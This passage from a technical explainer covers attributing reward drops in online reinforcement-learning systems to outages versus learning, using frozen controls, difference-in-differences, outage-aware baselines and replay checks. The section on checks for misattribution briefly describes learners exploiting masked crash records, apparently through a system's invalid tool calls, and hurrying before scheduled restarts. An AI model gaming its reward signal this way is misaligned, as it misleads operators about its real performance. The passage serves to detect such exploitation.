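Suppose the learner's average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.40 during a failure:

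| Group | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Frozen control | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Learner minus control | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the control's change from the learner's is called difference-in-differences:

(0.40 − 0.50) − (0.39 − 0.48) = −0.01

The control group shared 0.09 of the learner's 0.10 fall, leaving 0.01 specific to the learner. Without the control group, the operator might have blamed the policy for the whole fall and rolled back a learner that was still ahead.

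The remaining 0.01 may be noise. If every reward is 0 or 1 and each group has 10,000 independent visits in each period, the standard error is also about 0.01. Halving the standard error takes about 39,000 visits per group in each period. That many visits are hard to collect during a short outage if the control group receives only a small share of the traffic.

The calculation assumes that both groups' rewards would have changed by the same amount if the learner had also stopped learning. This assumption can fail even in a simple outage. If the outage removes the same share of clicks from both groups, each should keep 81% of its reward, the share the control group kept (0.39/0.48). The learner's reward should then fall to 0.406, which leaves only 0.006 unexplained.

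Equal exposure matters as much here as it did in comparing two articles. Suppose the outage eliminates the reward from every visit it affects. If it affects 20% of the learner's visits and 18.75% of the control's, reward falls by exactly 0.10 for the learner and 0.09 for the control. The 0.01 difference comes entirely from the difference in exposure. This could happen if the learner had moved towards videos that need a server the control rarely uses.

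Data shared between groups can hide a real error. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that a comparison is valid only if one group's results don't depend on what the other group receives. This condition fails if the models train on pooled data or use inputs that the system updates from everyone's behaviour. A control with frozen parameters is therefore not really frozen if it uses a live input such as "clicks on this article in the past hour".

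Suppose the outage itself lowers performance by 0.06 in both groups. False zeros in the log then lower the learner's performance by another 0.04 through its updates, and the control's by another 0.03 through its live inputs. The total falls are again 0.10 and 0.09, so the operator would attribute a fall of 0.01 to learning from bad data when the actual fall was 0.04.

In a simulation, Jeunen showed that pooling data between methods can reverse their ranking. Five bandit methods chose among 11 items for two million rounds. With pooled data, methods that mostly picked the item with the best record did very well because they benefited from the others' exploration. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling won, and a method that explored in 5% of rounds rose from last place to second. The simulation is deliberately simple, and Jeunen leaves the size of the bias in real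 experiments to later work, but the result is still a good reason to keep the control's data and inputs separate.

A frozen policy also goes out of date. In MSN's test this happened within days, so a control frozen a month before an outage would already be falling behind the learning policy when the outage began. The operator can freeze a fresh copy just before planned maintenance, but needs to renew the control regularly to be ready for unplanned failures.

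Some systems can't keep their test groups from affecting each other. At Lyft, a driver matched to a rider in one group is no longer available to riders in the other. Lyft avoids this problem by switching a policy on and off over time, which Behdin and colleagues call a switchback experiment, but an outage can then affect one policy more than the other.

### Baselines that include outside events

The control's average can also help the learner during training. A policy-gradient learner usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, before it updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the main rule, which is that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it does not depend on the sampled action. With two actions, A and B, and a probability p of choosing A, the baseline b changes A's logit on average by

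p × [−b × (1 − p)] + (1 − p) × [b × p] = 0

The terms cancel only if b is the same for both actions, but b may vary with anything else, including whether there was an outage.

Suppose a policy chooses A and B equally often. In normal hours A earns 5 and B earns 4, and an outage lowers both by 4. To keep the numbers simple, half of all hours are outages. The usual baseline is the overall average of 2.5. A baseline that includes the outage is 4.5 in normal hours and 0.5 in outages. With a step size of 1, A's logit changes as follows:

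| Hour and action | Reward | Change with the usual baseline | Change with the outage in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, A | 5 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Normal, B | 4 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Outage, A | 1 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Outage, B | 0 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Both baselines give the right average, but the usual one moves the logit the wrong way half the time. As with the battery swaps, these errors cancel only over many outages.

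*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for systems driven by outside inputs. In its main example, a program sends each arriving job to one of two servers and loses reward while jobs wait. The best choice is the shorter queue, but if a burst of large jobs follows, the queues grow and the choice looks bad. A backlog after an outage would have the same effect.

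Mao and colleagues use a baseline that takes in the whole sequence of later arrivals. That sequence isn't available to the policy when it acts, but the trainer can read it from the log afterwards. They prove that this adds no bias as long as the inputs do not depend on the actions. In the two-server example, the variance of the updates fell by a factor of 50 and the reward in tests rose by 33%.

Mao and colleagues learned such a baseline by running the policy many times on the same input sequence. This is easy in a simulator, but an operator cannot repeat a real outage. A control group that runs on a frozen policy at the same time is a rough substitute. Its average reward in the same hour reflects the outage, and the learner's choice for one visitor normally does not affect visitors in the control group.

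The rule matters most when the policy helps to cause the outage. Suppose showing a video earns a reward of 5 if the server stays up, showing a text earns 4, and both earn 0 if the server fails. The video causes the server to fail on 50% of its showings, and the server fails on 10% of text showings. The true average reward is 2.5 for the video and 3.6 for the text, so the learner should prefer the text.

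If the policy shows the video and the text equally often, a baseline that depends on whether the server is up is 4.36 when it is up and 0 when it is down. The video then gets +0.64 when it works and 0 when it brings down the server, while the text gets −0.36 when it works. On average the video's logit rises by 0.16 per step, when it should fall by 0.28. Before using an incident in a baseline, an operator therefore has to check that the policy did not contribute to it.

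In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) have the learner identify the relevant outside events itself. They describe the aim as separating skill from luck. For example, a girl who plays football badly but wins because of a strong teammate should not take the win as evidence that she played well. Their method trains one network to summarize what happened after an action, so that the summary predicts the total reward. It trains a second network to predict the action from the summary, and penalizes the first for including any information that improves that prediction.

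In one test, an agent had to pick up a key that later opened a door worth 1 point. In between, it collected ten apples, each worth either 1 or 10 points depending on the episode. The apple total therefore varied randomly by up to 90 points between episodes, which obscured the point earned with the key. The method quickly learned to open the door, while a standard learner needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time.

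The penalty is essential. If the summary reveals the action, the baseline can predict the reward completely and the advantage drops to zero. The agent then attributes everything to chance and stops learning. A milder version of this appeared in a simple test with very little randomness, where the method did worse than the standard learner because its summaries were not fully independent of the action. Mesnard and colleagues also derive a correction for summaries that do depend on the action, which multiplies the baseline by

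P(action) / P(action, given the summary)

In the video example this restores the correct average change of −0.28, but in general such ratios can add a lot of noise.

A more recent approach predicts what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same outside conditions. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model to edit a recorded episode to fit another action, and they use the predicted rewards of the edited episodes as the baseline. An ordinary model would also have to predict the outside events, which this model takes from the recording. Kim and colleagues find that their models are easier to learn and lead to better policies when the effects of actions are more predictable than the environment. Outages seem to fit this case, since their timing is hard to predict but their effect on a given page may be simple. The model still needs data on how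 actions turn out during outages, and a deployed system may have little of it.

### Checks for misattribution

An operator can use these records to look for misattribution directly, most simply by comparing the share of masked records across policy versions. If the versions run on the same servers at the same time, and crashes are unrelated to the policy, the shares should be about equal. With 10,000 attempts per version and a normal masking rate of 2%, a rise to 2.6% in one version is about three standard errors.

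The rate of masked records may rise because the policy has learned to exploit the mask, or because attempts have become longer and so have more random crashes. To tell these apart, the operator should also compare crashes per hour of running time and split the rate by reason. Composer's invalid tool calls would have shown up as a rise in one kind of masked record, with no matching rise in server faults.

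The operator can look for front-loading by sorting decisions by the time left until the next planned interruption. Suppose the recorded reward for Y, the slower of the two items compared earlier, falls as a log shutdown approaches, while X's holds steady until the last two hours. The log is then probably missing Y's later rewards. Payment records or another independent source can help confirm this.

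The operator should also check whether the learner chooses the quick reward more often just before a 2 am restart, which would suggest that it is hurrying. Users may want different things at that hour, so a control policy frozen before the restarts began is a useful comparison. The operator can also move the restart to 4 am on some nights. If the hurrying moves to 4 am at once, the learner is probably responding to the schedule. If it stays at 2 am, the learner has more likely associated the hour itself with lost rewards.

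The most direct check is to replay the updates without the incident. The operator first loads the last checkpoint from before the incident and reruns all the logged updates, which should reproduce the system's actual parameters, as in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. A second run leaves out the records with that incident's identifier or uses their corrected rewards. The difference between the two runs is the incident's direct effect on the learner.

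For the fast learner in the click-log example, two hours of zeros lowered the estimated click rate from 2% to 0.5%. A replay without those zeros would give 2%, so the outage accounts for 1.5 percentage points. After four hours of clean data, only about 0.09 points of that drop would remain, because the weight of old data halves every hour. The Oralytics algorithm, by contrast, used its whole history in every weekly update, so a bad record would affect every later version until someone removed it.

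A replay can understate the damage because it uses the data the system later collected. If the outage made the site stop showing article A, the later log contains few showings of A in either run. Propensities can correct for this only if the site still sometimes showed A.

Removing any two hours of data will change the policy a little. The operator can therefore repeat the replay several times, each time leaving out an ordinary two-hour period from a similar time of day. If leaving out these periods changes the policy as much as leaving out the outage does, the outage probably had little effect on the policy.
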